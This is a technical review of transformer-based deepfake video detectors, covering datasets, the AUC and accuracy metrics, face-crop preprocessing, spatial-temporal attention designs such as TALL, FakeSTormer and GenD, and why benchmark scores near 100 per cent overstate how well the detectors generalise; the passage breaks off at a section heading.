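# Transformer-based deepfake video detection: interpretable spatial-temporal attention and the limits of high benchmark scores

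## What a deepfake video detector must decide and how it is scored

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network or similar software has altered or generated a person's face, expression or speech. A deepfake detector takes in a video and outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should be high for a deepfake and low for an ordinary recording. Many recent detectors use a transformer, a type of neural network that compares parts of an image with one another, and some score close to 100 per cent on familiar test sets. How meaningful such a result is depends on the fakes and footage in the test set and on how the testers combined thousands of outputs into one percentage.

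According to Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Celeb-DF++*, the word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when it meant only face swaps, and has since come to cover a wide range of AI forgery. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, used a narrower definition that required both a swapped face and a deep neural network, and called fakes made without machine learning "cheapfakes". For borderline cases, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, count a dubbed clip as real if the images were not altered, and a lip-synced clip as fake because software reshaped the mouth to fit new words. That rule suits a detector that receives only the images and so cannot detect a cloned voice over genuine footage.

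### Types of manipulation

A face swap puts one person's face onto another person in an existing video. According to *BabelFake* (2026), it replaces only the visible identity and keeps the target video's motion, facial expression and original audio. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic method, which uses autoencoders. These networks have an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. The two people share one encoder, but each has a separate decoder. Running the first person's encoded frame through the second person's decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's pose and expression.

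The network handles only a crop of the face, so the background, body and most of the hair stay as the camera recorded them, apart from slight changes across the whole frame when the video is saved again. In the pipeline of Dolhansky and colleagues, software finds the face, crops it and resizes it to 256 by 256 pixels, and the network generates a replacement of the same size. The software then cuts out the new face with a mask and pastes it onto the original full-resolution frame. It blends only a narrow band along the edge, because blending the whole area tends to produce an average of the two people. The traces of the swap therefore lie inside the face and along the seam, whose position varies between methods. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes swaps that reach from chin to eyebrow and cheek to cheek, whereas Dolhansky's group included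 the forehead because a mask that stops at the eyebrows can leave a face with two pairs of eyebrows.

Face reenactment keeps the person but replaces their expression with one copied from someone else. Older systems paste the result back into the frame, much as a face swap does. One of them, NeuralTextures, alters only the mouth region in the version Rössler and colleagues used. Newer software often generates the entire frame, as Li and colleagues point out, so a detector that relies on a seam may find none.

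Lip-sync changes only the mouth, to match a new audio track. Talking-face software also starts from audio but may generate the whole face, including its emotional expression. Some datasets also include avatars, which are videos made from one still picture. These categories overlap. Celeb-DF++ classifies the program LivePortrait as reenactment, while DeepSpeak, the webcam dataset that Richings and colleagues used, classifies it as an avatar generator.

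In fully generated video, a model produces every pixel from a text prompt, a picture or another video. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, treat detecting such video as a separate problem and exclude face deepfakes from their benchmark. The two problems differ because a detector can compare a swapped face with the genuine surroundings in the same frame, whereas a fully generated frame has no genuine part to compare against.

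### Tokens and self-attention

A transformer first cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its token. (In some video models one token stands for the same patch across a few frames.) A face crop of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 pixels, gives 256 tokens. The network then updates every token with information from the others. This operation is self-attention, and its formula is

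softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row. The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of K, so QKᵀ contains one number for every pair of tokens, which is large when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key vector, keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the total for its row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

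Suppose there are three patches, and the scaled matches for the first are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first value 79 per cent of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two. A real network runs several such operations in parallel and stacks them in dozens of layers. Spatial attention applies the weighting to patches within one frame, while temporal attention applies it to the same patch position in successive frames.

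Attention is appealing for deepfake detection because it can relate a patch of cheek directly to a patch of neck or hair on the far side of the crop. *A Timely Survey on Vision Transformer for Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built around this idea, UIA-ViT, which learns how consistent the blocks of a face are with each other without anyone marking which pixels are fake. But nothing in the attention formula is specific to faces or forgery. Training on labelled examples sets the values in the three tables, so the examples matter at least as much as the architecture. The tables may come to measure a mismatch at the edge of a face, or something irrelevant that happens to separate the real videos from the fake ones.

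### The datasets

FaceForensics++ (FF++) is the standard training set. Rössler and colleagues downloaded 1,000 YouTube videos and ran four manipulation methods on them: DeepFakes and FaceSwap, which swap faces, and Face2Face and NeuralTextures, which reenact them. They screened the clips by hand for nearly frontal, unobstructed faces because the methods failed on others. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) objected in *Celeb-DF* that the fakes in the datasets of the time looked worse than those on the internet, and made better ones from celebrity interviews. Most later datasets add newer software or other footage. Deepfake-Eval-2024 consists of clips that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service, rather than fakes generated for the dataset.

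| Dataset and year | Real / fake videos | Manipulation types | Source of the real footage | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ (2019) | 1,000 / 4,000 | Face swap, reenactment | YouTube | Rössler and colleagues |
| Celeb-DF v2 (2019) | 590 / 5,639 | Face swap | YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities | Li and colleagues, 2019 |
| DFDC (2020) | 23,654 / 104,500 | Mostly face swap | Paid actors, filmed for the purpose | Dolhansky and colleagues |
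| DeepSpeak v2 (2025) | 9,376 / 7,209 | Lip-sync, face swap, avatar | People talking to webcams | Richings and colleagues |
| Celeb-DF++ (2025) | 590 / 53,196 | Face swap, reenactment, talking face | The same interviews as Celeb-DF v2 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 (2025) | 1,072 / 964 | Whatever circulated in 2024 | Social media and user uploads | Chandra and colleagues |
| AIGVDBench (2026) | 20,000 / 422,000 | Fully generated video | OpenVid-HD, a public video collection | Ma and colleagues |

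The Celeb-DF v2 and Celeb-DF++ rows share test videos. According to *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), the test portion of Celeb-DF++ has 178 real and 5,240 fake videos, including the whole test portion of Celeb-DF v2, which consists of the same 178 real videos and 340 of the fakes. How well a detector classifies those 178 real videos therefore affects its scores on both datasets.

FF++ also comes in three levels of compression. c0 has no added compression, though YouTube had already compressed the source clips. Rössler and colleagues made the other two by saving the videos again with H.264, a common web video format that shrinks files by discarding fine detail. c23 is light compression, which they call visually nearly lossless, and c40 is heavy. The numbers are the encoder's quality setting, where higher means worse. Some papers call the three levels raw, HQ and LQ instead. Detectors are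 usually trained on c23, and a result on FF++ is hard to interpret unless the compression level is given.

Compression also makes it harder for people to tell real images from fakes. In the same study, 204 participants, mostly computer science students, looked at single images for two to six seconds and said whether each was real. Half were real, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Participants were right 68.7 per cent of the time on uncompressed images, 66.6 per cent at c23 and 58.7 per cent at c40.

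### From outputs to a percentage

Many detectors judge one frame at a time. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) score a video by averaging the fake-scores of 32 evenly spaced frames. Results can be frame-level, with each frame counted as a test item, or video-level, with each video counted as one. Averaging cancels errors that vary from frame to frame, so video-level results are usually higher and should not be ranked alongside frame-level ones. Averaging can also hide signs of a fake that appear in only some frames. If 8 of the 32 frames show those signs and score 0.9, while the other 24 score 0.1, the video scores 0.3.

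Some videos get no score. Yermakov's group tested on 5,000 DFDC videos, but the result excludes 296 because the software that locates faces failed on them. Chandra and colleagues likewise exclude any file on which a detector fails to run.

The most common summary is AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real videos wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, with ties counting half.

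If a detector scores two real videos at 0.2 and 0.6, and three fakes at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, there are six ways to pair a real video with a fake. The fake scores higher in five of them, all except the pair with the real video at 0.6 and the fake at 0.5, so the AUC is five sixths, or 83 per cent. Random scores would give about 50 per cent.

Accuracy is the share of videos that the detector labels correctly, and it requires a threshold. If every score of 0.5 or above counts as fake, four of the five videos get the right label, so accuracy is 80 per cent. With the threshold at 0.8, it is 60 per cent. The AUC is 83 per cent in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves their order and the AUC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 every video then passes as real and accuracy falls to 40 per cent.

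Richings and colleagues trained a detector on the first version of DeepSpeak and tested it on the second. Its AUC was 90.2 per cent, but its accuracy was only 69.5 per cent. It classified 96 per cent of the real videos correctly but only 64 per cent of the fakes. Most of the newer fakes still scored higher than most real videos, but many fell below the cut-off for being labelled fake.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of fakes in the test. The accuracy figures that Richings and colleagues report for real videos, for fakes and for both together are consistent only if about 83 per cent of the videos they scored were fake. But they list 1,416 fakes and 1,863 real videos in the test set, and on that mix the same detector's accuracy would have been about 82 per cent. On the test portion of Celeb-DF++, a program that labels every video fake is 97 per cent accurate, with an AUC of 50. Neither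 accuracy nor AUC shows how well a detector will work on a platform where fakes are rare, because that depends on the proportion of fakes there and on the threshold the operator sets.

### Three kinds of test

An in-dataset test scores a detector on held-out videos from the same dataset it was trained on. Rössler and colleagues divided their 1,000 source videos into 720 for training, 140 for validation (choosing settings) and 140 for testing. Each source video has four fakes, so the test set contains 140 real and 560 fake videos. These videos have the same origin as the training videos, and the fakes were made with the same four programs.

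A cross-manipulation test leaves one manipulation type out of training and tests on it, with the dataset and source footage unchanged. On FF++, this often means leaving out a single method, such as training on DeepFakes, FaceSwap and Face2Face and testing on NeuralTextures. In the default set-up of AIGVDBench, Ma and colleagues apply a similar test to fully generated video. They train on the output of one generator, Open-Sora, and test on the others, with all real videos drawn from one collection. This does not fully isolate the effect of the generator, because the clips from closed commercial models include official demonstrations and material shared by users, which also differ in content.

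A cross-dataset test uses a dataset that contributed nothing to training. Detectors are usually trained on FF++ and tested on Celeb-DF v2, DFDC and others; Yermakov and colleagues used 14 such test sets. This is much closer to real use than an in-dataset test, but the people, cameras, forgery software and compression may all change at once, so a drop in the score does not show which change caused it.

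Training on one dataset and testing on another may not be a full cross-dataset test, because the two can have much in common. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) train on Celeb-DF v2 and test on Celeb-DF++. Both datasets draw on the same 590 interviews, so the main change is the forgery software. The two versions of DeepSpeak differ more, with different people and different forgery software, but everyone in both is talking to a webcam.

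## From video file to score: face crops and attention over space and time

Most of a video never reaches the detector. Software picks a few dozen frames, cuts out the face and shrinks it to a small square, and the transformer works only on those squares. A ten-second clip in full HD (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) at 25 frames a second holds about 518 million pixels. Thirty-two face crops of 224 by 224 pixels hold 1.6 million, about 0.3 per cent of the total. If the trace of a manipulation lies in the discarded part, no attention mechanism can recover it.

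### Cutting out the face

Yermakov and colleagues prepare their videos with preprocessing steps from DeepfakeBench, a public benchmark for comparing detectors. The software takes 32 evenly spaced frames from each video and runs RetinaFace, a face-detection network, on each frame. It keeps the largest face and predicts landmarks, which are points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It uses these to align the face so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same places in every crop. It then crops the image to a box around the aligned face, enlarged by a factor of 1.3, and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. Finally, it saves the crop in a lossless format, which adds no compression traces.

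The spacing of the sampled frames determines which traces of manipulation they can contain. In a ten-second clip, 32 evenly spaced frames are about a third of a second apart. Wide spacing helps catch a fake that shows in only part of the clip, but it misses flicker between one frame of the video and the next. Detectors that compare frames therefore tend to use consecutive ones. Nguyen, Astrid and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection*, test their detector, FakeSTormer, on 32 consecutive frames, which is 1.3 seconds of video at 25 frames a second. If the altered passage is elsewhere in the video, all 32 frames are genuine. Xu, Liang and colleagues, in *TALL*, combine the two approaches by dividing the video into eight segments and taking four consecutive frames from a random point in each.

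When the software finds no face in a video, the detector has nothing to score. Most of the videos that Yermakov and colleagues lost this way came from DFDC, where they lost 185 of 2,500 real videos and 111 of 2,500 fakes. They list covered faces, extreme poses and low resolution as causes. Anyone running a detector has to decide what to do with such videos. Keeping only the largest face can also fail, and this failure is harder to notice. If a video shows two people and only the one farther from the camera is fake, the crop contains a genuine face, so the detector can classify the crop correctly and still miss the fake.

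The box has to be larger than the face because the seam of a face swap may lie at the face's edge or just beyond it. A factor of 1.3 leaves a margin of 15 per cent of the face's width on each side. Nguyen and colleagues use a factor of 1.25, while Xu and colleagues add 30 per cent on every side, which makes the box 1.6 times as wide as the face. A wider margin includes more neck, hair and background to compare with the face, but leaves fewer pixels for the face itself. In a crop 224 pixels wide, the face spans about 172 pixels at a factor of 1.3 and 140 at 1.6.

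Resizing then removes fine detail from large faces. If a face is 600 pixels wide in the original, its box is 780 pixels wide, and after resizing to 224 pixels, each pixel of the crop stands for about 12 original ones. Skin texture that the forgery software failed to reproduce may disappear. If a face is only 100 pixels wide, resizing stretches its 130-pixel box to 224 pixels, and the added pixels contain no new information.

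Cropping each frame separately also adds movement that isn't in the video. The face detector places a new box in every frame, and small errors make the crop shift or change scale even when the head is still. With patches 16 pixels wide, a four-pixel shift replaces a quarter of what each patch shows. A deepfake detector that compares the same patch position across frames receives this jitter mixed with any flicker from the forgery. Real videos have the jitter too, so it is mostly noise that can hide a weak signal.

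Nguyen's group had the same problem when making artificial fakes for training, because landmarks can jump between frames. When a jump exceeds a threshold, they move the landmarks only part of the way. For example, a jump three times the reference distance becomes a third as long. They don't smooth everything, because that would also remove the small errors they want the network to learn from. Another option is to use one fixed box throughout a short clip. This removes the jitter, but a moving head then shifts across the grid of patches.

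### From patches to a score

Each crop contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in 14 rows of 14. The network takes the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values in each patch as a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the patch's token.

The network makes two additions before the first attention layer. The first is a learned vector added to every token to encode its position. *ViViT* (2021), which introduced an early family of video transformers, explains that this is needed because attention treats its tokens as an unordered set. Without it, swapping the mouth patch with a forehead patch would not change the outcome. The second addition is the classification token, an extra token that does not represent any patch. It starts from a learned value, takes in information from the other tokens at every layer and ends up as a summary of the whole input.

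A small classifier turns the summary into two numbers, one for real and one for fake, and softmax turns those into probabilities. If the numbers are 1.0 for real and 2.5 for fake, the fake-score is 0.82. The detector averages the scores of all frames or clips to score the video.

This pooling can also lose evidence. The detector of Yermakov and colleagues summarizes each frame as 1,024 numbers and discards all the patch tokens after the last layer. A flaw confined to one patch affects the score only if it has changed the classification token by then.

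### Joint and factorised attention

So far each frame has gone through the network alone. To pick up a change over time, the network must pass information between tokens from different frames. Joint attention does this by putting all the patches of a clip into one set and comparing each with every other. Sixteen frames of 196 patches make 3,136 tokens, which gives about 9.8 million pairs (3,136²) in every layer.

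Factorised attention, also known as divided or decomposed attention, computes attention in separate temporal and spatial steps. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog Generation with Transformer-based Video Representations* (2022) describes the version in TimeSformer, a video transformer that Bertasius, Wang and Torresani published in 2021. Each layer applies temporal attention, then spatial attention, then a small feed-forward network.

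The temporal step compares 16 × 16 pairs at each of 196 positions, or 50,176 pairs in total. The spatial step compares 196 × 196 pairs in each of 16 frames, or 614,656 in total. Together, the two steps compare about 0.66 million pairs, a fifteenth of the number for joint attention. For T frames of N patches, joint attention compares (TN)² pairs and factorised attention compares TN(T + N). Nguyen and colleagues give the complexities as T²N² and T² + N², but their second expression counts temporal attention at only one patch position and spatial attention in only one frame. It would imply a reduction of more than 250-fold.

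Even the fifteen-fold saving overstates the difference in total work, because an attention layer also has to make the queries, keys and values and mix the results. This takes 4TNC² multiplications in Xu and colleagues' formula, where C is the length of a token, or 7.4 billion for 16 frames and a common token length of 768. The comparisons and weighted averages add 15.1 billion in joint attention and only 1.0 billion in factorised attention. But factorised attention has two steps with separate matrices, so it needs the 7.4 billion twice. The totals are 22.5 billion for joint attention and 15.8 billion for factorised attention, a saving of 30 per cent. The saving grows on longer clips. With 64 frames, the totals are about 271 billion and 64 billion.

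*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words, What is a Video Worth?* (2021) reduces computation by first processing each frame separately into a single vector, then applying temporal attention only to these vectors.

| Form of attention | Pairs per layer, 16 frames | Pairs per layer, 64 frames | What temporal attention compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9.8 million | 157 million | Every patch with every patch in the clip |
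| Factorised | 0.66 million | 3.3 million | The same patch position in all frames |
| Frame summaries | 0.61 million | 2.5 million | One vector per frame |

(For frame summaries, the counts combine one spatial and one temporal layer.)

These methods reduce computation by leaving out some direct comparisons between patches. Under factorised attention, a patch of jaw in one frame can affect a patch of neck in another only through an intermediate token, though this matters little with a dozen layers. The reliance on a fixed position matters more, because a patch position holds the same part of the face only as long as the crops line up. With frame summaries, temporal attention can detect a slight twitch at the edge of the jaw only if the single vector that represents the whole frame preserves it.

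### Working with differences between frames

Detectors can benefit from looking across frames because most forgery software edits one frame at a time, so its errors need not match from frame to frame. Yan (2025), in *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug and Play Video Level Blending*, found that eyes, noses and other features in realistic fakes drift and flicker slightly even when two consecutive frames look almost still. *Delving into Sequential Patches* (2022) adds that these differences are local and that common image disturbances do not easily erase them. Its detector, LTTD, therefore divides the video into small regions and applies attention to the sequence of patches in each.

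Subtracting each frame from the next makes such changes easier to detect. Suppose the brightness of one spot on a cheek is 140, 141 and 140 in three frames of a real recording, and 140, 146 and 139 in a fake. Either set of values could come from an ordinary face, but the differences, 1 and −1 in the real recording and 6 and −7 in the fake, are easy to tell apart. *Spatiotemporal Inconsistency Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* (2021) used temporal differences in a network without a transformer. On NeuralTextures, the FF++ method that alters only the mouth, a version that took temporal differences separately along the horizontal and vertical directions scored 91.78 per cent, against 87.5 for one that used a plain spatial difference.

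*ISTVT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines factorised spatial-temporal attention with a "self-subtract" mechanism, intended to capture both spatial artefacts and inconsistency over time. As in the cheek example, if temporal attention works on the difference between a token and the token at the same position one frame earlier, skin tone, lighting and identity largely cancel out, while the spatial step can still use the full appearance of each frame. Head movement and crop jitter do not cancel, so the network still has to learn to tell them from forgery. Separating space from time also let Zhao's group draw a relevance map for each. TALL and FakeSTormer both use ISTVT as a point of comparison.

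### Tiling a clip into one picture

Xu and colleagues avoid temporal attention. Their method, Thumbnail Layout (TALL), shrinks four consecutive face crops to 112 by 112 pixels each and arranges them two by two in a 224 by 224 image. An ordinary image network then processes this thumbnail as a single photograph, using the same amount of computation as for one full-size crop.

Their preferred network is Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to square windows and shifts the windows between layers. Swin compares patches of the same frame when a window lies inside one tile, and patches of different frames when it straddles a seam. It also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, which makes the picture coarser, and in the last of the four stages one window covers all four frames. Xu's group doubled the window width in the first three stages, from 7 tokens to 14, so that attention could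 compare patches across more frames. This raised the AUC on Celeb-DF v2 from 85.6 to 87.6, but doubling the width again lowered it to 86.7.

During training they also blank out a square in the same place in all four tiles. The network has to use other parts of the face, and the square creates no false change between frames. This added another 3.2 points.

The method reduces resolution. Each frame keeps a quarter of its pixels, and with Xu's wide margin the face is only about 70 pixels across. Nine tiles in the same space scored 83.2 on Celeb-DF v2, about the same as the network without tiling, and sixteen tiles scored lower, at 80.2. Keeping four tiles at full size raised the score from 87.6 to 88.2 but took almost four times the computation. Xu suggests that the shrinking also explains weaker results on heavily compressed FF++ videos.

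In a tiled picture, the right edge of one frame also touches the left edge of the next, and an ordinary position code treats them as adjacent parts of a scene. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Inconsistency via Thumbnail Layout for Face Deepfake Detection*, therefore add a code for the frame that each patch comes from. The improved detector, TALL++, also has a module that relates different regions of the face to one another and a training term that favours similar features in neighbouring frames. It scored 92.0 on Celeb-DF v2, against 90.8 for the original.

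### Training on the seam and its movement

FakeSTormer keeps factorised attention but changes what the network has to predict. It builds on TimeSformer, which normally summarises the whole clip in one classification token. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this mixes spatial and temporal evidence, so the network may rely on whichever kind of flaw is easier to detect. They replace the single token with a spatial token for each frame and a temporal token for each patch position. A spatial token exchanges information only with patches in its frame, and a temporal token only with patches at its position across frames. The tokens pass through 12 layers, and a small network turns the temporal tokens into the fake-score.

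Two extra branches train the network to locate blending traces. They need examples in which the seam is known exactly, so Nguyen's group trains on pseudo-fakes, made by blending a real face with an altered copy of itself. Each comes with a mask M that records, for every pixel, how much of the altered copy went into the blend. From the mask they compute

B = 4M(1 − M)

B is 0 where the picture is entirely original or entirely altered, and it peaks at 1 where the two mix equally. At M = 0.9, B is 0.36. Each patch takes the highest value of B among its pixels. Nguyen's group calls patches with high values vulnerable, meaning most likely to contain blending traces.

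The temporal branch predicts how much B changes in each patch from one frame to the next. If a patch goes from 0.2 to 0.9, the change is 0.7. The branch applies two layers of filters to the patch tokens. Each filter covers three frames but only one patch position, so the branch has to find the change in a patch without using neighbouring patches.

The spatial branch predicts one number per frame from the spatial tokens. The target is 0 for a real video and the highest B in the frame for a pseudo-fake. That maximum varies because training blanks out some of the most vulnerable patches, at the same positions throughout the clip. The blanking, too, pushes the network to learn from less obvious parts of the seam.

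Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors, with a weight of 0.8 for the real-or-fake decision, 100 for the temporal branch and 0.2 for the spatial branch. The weights do not measure importance, because the temporal error is a squared difference and the other two are cross-entropies, which are on a different scale. The branch outputs also indicate where and when the network has detected traces of manipulation.

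All this assumes that a fake has a seam, which newer software that generates the entire frame need not leave.

### Scoring frames separately

Yermakov and colleagues take the opposite approach with GenD, which has no temporal component. It starts from a large image encoder already trained on huge collections of pictures. They tried CLIP from OpenAI and two encoders from Meta, Perception Encoder and DINOv3. Each has about 304 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and training GenD changes only roughly 100,000 of them, or 0.03 per cent.

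Nearly all of these belong to layer normalisation, a step that occurs throughout the transformer. For each token it computes

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where x is one entry of the token, μ is the mean of all its entries and σ their standard deviation. The scale γ and the offset β are learned, with a separate pair for each entry. Changing them can strengthen or weaken features that the encoder already computes, but it leaves the large matrices that compute those features as they were. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs may already register slight differences in texture that were of little use for naming objects. Tuning γ and β can make more of them.

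The restriction guards against overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it fails on others. When Yermakov's group trained all of CLIP's parameters, the average AUC on 13 other datasets was 57.9, little better than chance. Training only the normalisation layers and the classifier raised it to 90.8.

GenD also scales each frame's summary vector to length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. Training adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The alignment term is the average squared distance between examples of the same class, and reducing it pulls those examples together. The uniformity term is the logarithm of the average of e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between two examples, and reducing it spreads the examples over the sphere. With CLIP, these terms raised the average over 14 datasets from 90.3 to 91.2, so most of GenD's performance comes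 from the encoder and the normalisation layers.

GenD processes 120 frames a second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the 32 crops from a video take only about a quarter of a second. Finding and aligning the faces takes extra time.

### Whether temporal attention earns its cost

ISTVT seems to gain little from its extra computation. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, it needs 455.8 billion operations and reaches an AUC of 84.1 on Celeb-DF v2 after training on FF++. Swin alone, scoring single frames, needs 47.5 billion and reaches 83.1, so ISTVT scores one point higher with nearly ten times the computation. However, Xu's group trained Swin themselves and copied the ISTVT result from its paper, so the two networks differ in more than how they handle time.

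TALL allows a cleaner comparison, because the network stays the same with and without tiling. On Celeb-DF v2, tiling raised the AUC of ResNet-50, an older image network without attention, from 76.4 to 80.9, and that of Swin from 83.1 to 87.6 before the masking. Xu's group also tested whether the order of the tiles mattered. With Swin, the AUC was 87.6 for the correct order, 86.7 for reverse order and 85.9 for random order. Two other networks showed the same ranking.

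Frame order evidently helps, but Swin still kept about three fifths of its gain when the order was random. This is hard to interpret because shuffling four frames removes the direction of movement but leaves the differences between them, so a network could still detect flicker. Four views of a face could also be better than one, whatever happens between them. A thumbnail made of the same frame four times would help separate these explanations, because it keeps the layout and removes every change. If most of the gain remained, it would have little to do with time.

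Nguyen and colleagues tested FakeSTormer with different clip lengths. It scored 92.4 on Celeb-DF v2 with either 4 or 8 frames at a time, and 92.8 with 16. The average over all six of their test datasets rose from 87.8 to 88.2.

A gain of 0.4 points is too small to mean much on this dataset. The test set has 178 real videos, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 0.56 points. Retraining the same detector can also change the result. Yermakov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.9 points on Celeb-DF v2 across five runs of GenD with CLIP. Nguyen's group reports one figure per clip length, without a standard deviation.

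Even a precise figure would not answer the main question, because every version in the comparison includes temporal information. Four consecutive frames already contain three transitions, enough to show flicker. The temporal branch learns only from changes between neighbouring frames, so a longer clip mostly supplies more examples of such changes. The test measures the value of lengthening the clip from a sixth of a second to two thirds of a second.

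Longer clips also add little computation when the total number of frames is fixed. A 16-frame clip has four times as many tokens as a 4-frame clip, but 32 frames make two long clips or eight short ones. At 196 patches a frame, the long clips require 1.33 million attention pairs per layer in total and the short ones 1.25 million. Long clips mainly need more memory at one time.

Yermakov's group tried adding a single layer of self-attention between the classification tokens of different frames to GenD, and saw no noticeable improvement over plain averaging. This design takes little compute because it uses only a summary of each frame, but those summaries may contain little information about change over time. The standard preprocessing takes frames far apart, so rapid flicker is already lost, and a summary meant for judging one frame need not preserve the exact position of a nostril or an eyelid.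 The experiment is good evidence against adding that layer to GenD, but much weaker evidence against attention between patches in consecutive frames.

Yermakov and colleagues compiled Celeb-DF v2 scores for published detectors built on the same CLIP encoder. Two detectors that use sequences of frames score 94.7 and 95.0, and three that use single frames score 95.6, 95.7 and 96.0. The highest score, GenD's, is not an average over training runs, unlike their other results. GenD's mean over five runs was 94.6, slightly below both video detectors. These results show at most that careful use of single frames has matched temporal methods on this dataset.

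Training may explain part of that. *AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (Wang, 2023) found that a network able to use both spatial and temporal traces easily comes to rely on the spatial ones and ignore the temporal ones under ordinary training. The network was convolutional, applying small filters across space and time, but the same reasoning applies to a transformer. If single frames are enough to separate real from fake in the training set, the network can do well in training without learning temporal traces. A temporal layer can then appear useless even though the videos contain such traces.

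The opposite failure also occurs. When Nguyen and colleagues made pseudo-fakes by blending every frame independently, the altered area jumped between frames. A detector trained on these clips scored 48.4 on Celeb-DF v2, slightly worse than guessing. Keeping the blending settings constant through each clip raised the score to 84.1, and also smoothing the landmarks raised it to 90.7. They attribute the low score to the network overfitting to the obvious jumps, which better fakes do not have. The temporal part of a network can therefore have a very large effect, but whether it helps depends on the training examples.

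The choice of test videos matters too. All the fakes in Celeb-DF v2 are face swaps, which often show blending errors in a single frame. In a lip-sync fake, the mouth can look normal in every frame but move unnaturally. Yermakov and colleagues list lip movement among the cues GenD ignores. Of the 14 datasets, all three versions of GenD scored lowest on DeepSpeak v2, which includes lip-sync fakes and avatars, with scores between 77.7 and 79.4. The webcam footage and newer software in that dataset could also account for the drop. To find out, someone would have to train one encoder on the same consecutive frames with and without attention between patches over time, repeat each run several times, and report lip-sync results separately from face swaps.

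## Why scores on familiar test sets approach 100 per cent

On the FF++ test set, GenD, which scores single frames, almost always ranks fakes above real videos. Yermakov and colleagues trained it on FF++ at light compression (c23), and its average AUC was 98.0 with the CLIP encoder, 98.8 with DINOv3 and 98.9 with Perception Encoder. They ran the same test on two other CLIP-based detectors, Forensics Adapter and Effort. Forensics Adapter adds a second network that learns to find blending traces, and Effort freezes the main components of each weight matrix and trains only the rest.

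| Detector | Mean | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenD (Perception Encoder) | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| GenD (DINOv3) | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.7 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 98.0 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 95.5 |
| Forensics Adapter | 96.8 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 91.9 |
| Effort | 93.9 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 84.6 |

All five detectors do worst on NeuralTextures, which alters only the mouth. Small differences near the top of the scale mean little, because the test set has only 140 real videos. Larger differences also predict little about performance on other datasets. Forensics Adapter beats Effort by 2.9 points on FF++, but they average 88.4 and 88.5 respectively on the 14 datasets that Yermakov's group used for cross-dataset tests.

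A detector can get a high in-dataset score by learning traces that most forgery software leaves, the quirks of four particular programs, or some difference between the real and fake videos that has nothing to do with forgery. The score alone does not show which of these the detector learned.

### The same software and footage in training and testing

The training and test videos in FF++ are different clips, but the footage comes from one source, the same four programs made the fakes, and the compression and face-cropping are identical. If one program leaves a faint blur of a certain width along the jaw in the training videos, it leaves much the same blur in the test videos. A network that detects only this blur will do well on both sets.

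The similarity also makes the FF++ validation set nearly useless for deciding when to stop training, its usual purpose. Normally, the validation score rises while the network learns general patterns and falls once it starts to memorise its training examples. Yermakov's group found that every training run on FF++ quickly reached its best validation score and then showed almost no sign of overfitting. The score gave them no estimate of how well a detector would do on other datasets.

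In *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Yermakov, Cech and Matas (2025) had already run into this problem with GenD's predecessor. Their replacement validation set included 15 per cent of the test set, which probably makes that paper's test scores somewhat optimistic. For GenD, they took validation videos from the training and validation portions of Celeb-DF++, two versions of DeepSpeak and FFIW (another face-forgery dataset), and excluded the test videos. They trained GenD's weights on FF++ alone, but chose settings and stopping points with the help of four of the datasets on which they later tested it. Those four datasets are therefore a slightly easier test than the term "cross-dataset" suggests.

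Features specific to one forgery method can also hide more general ones. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), a network trained on face reenactment produced features that did not separate real faces from entirely synthetic ones at all. The researchers used a small classifier to find the directions in the feature space that encode the forgery method. When they suppressed those directions, a clear boundary between real and synthetic faces appeared. The network had apparently learned features common to both kinds of fake, but the method-specific ones had hidden them.

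### How little training it takes to fit FF++

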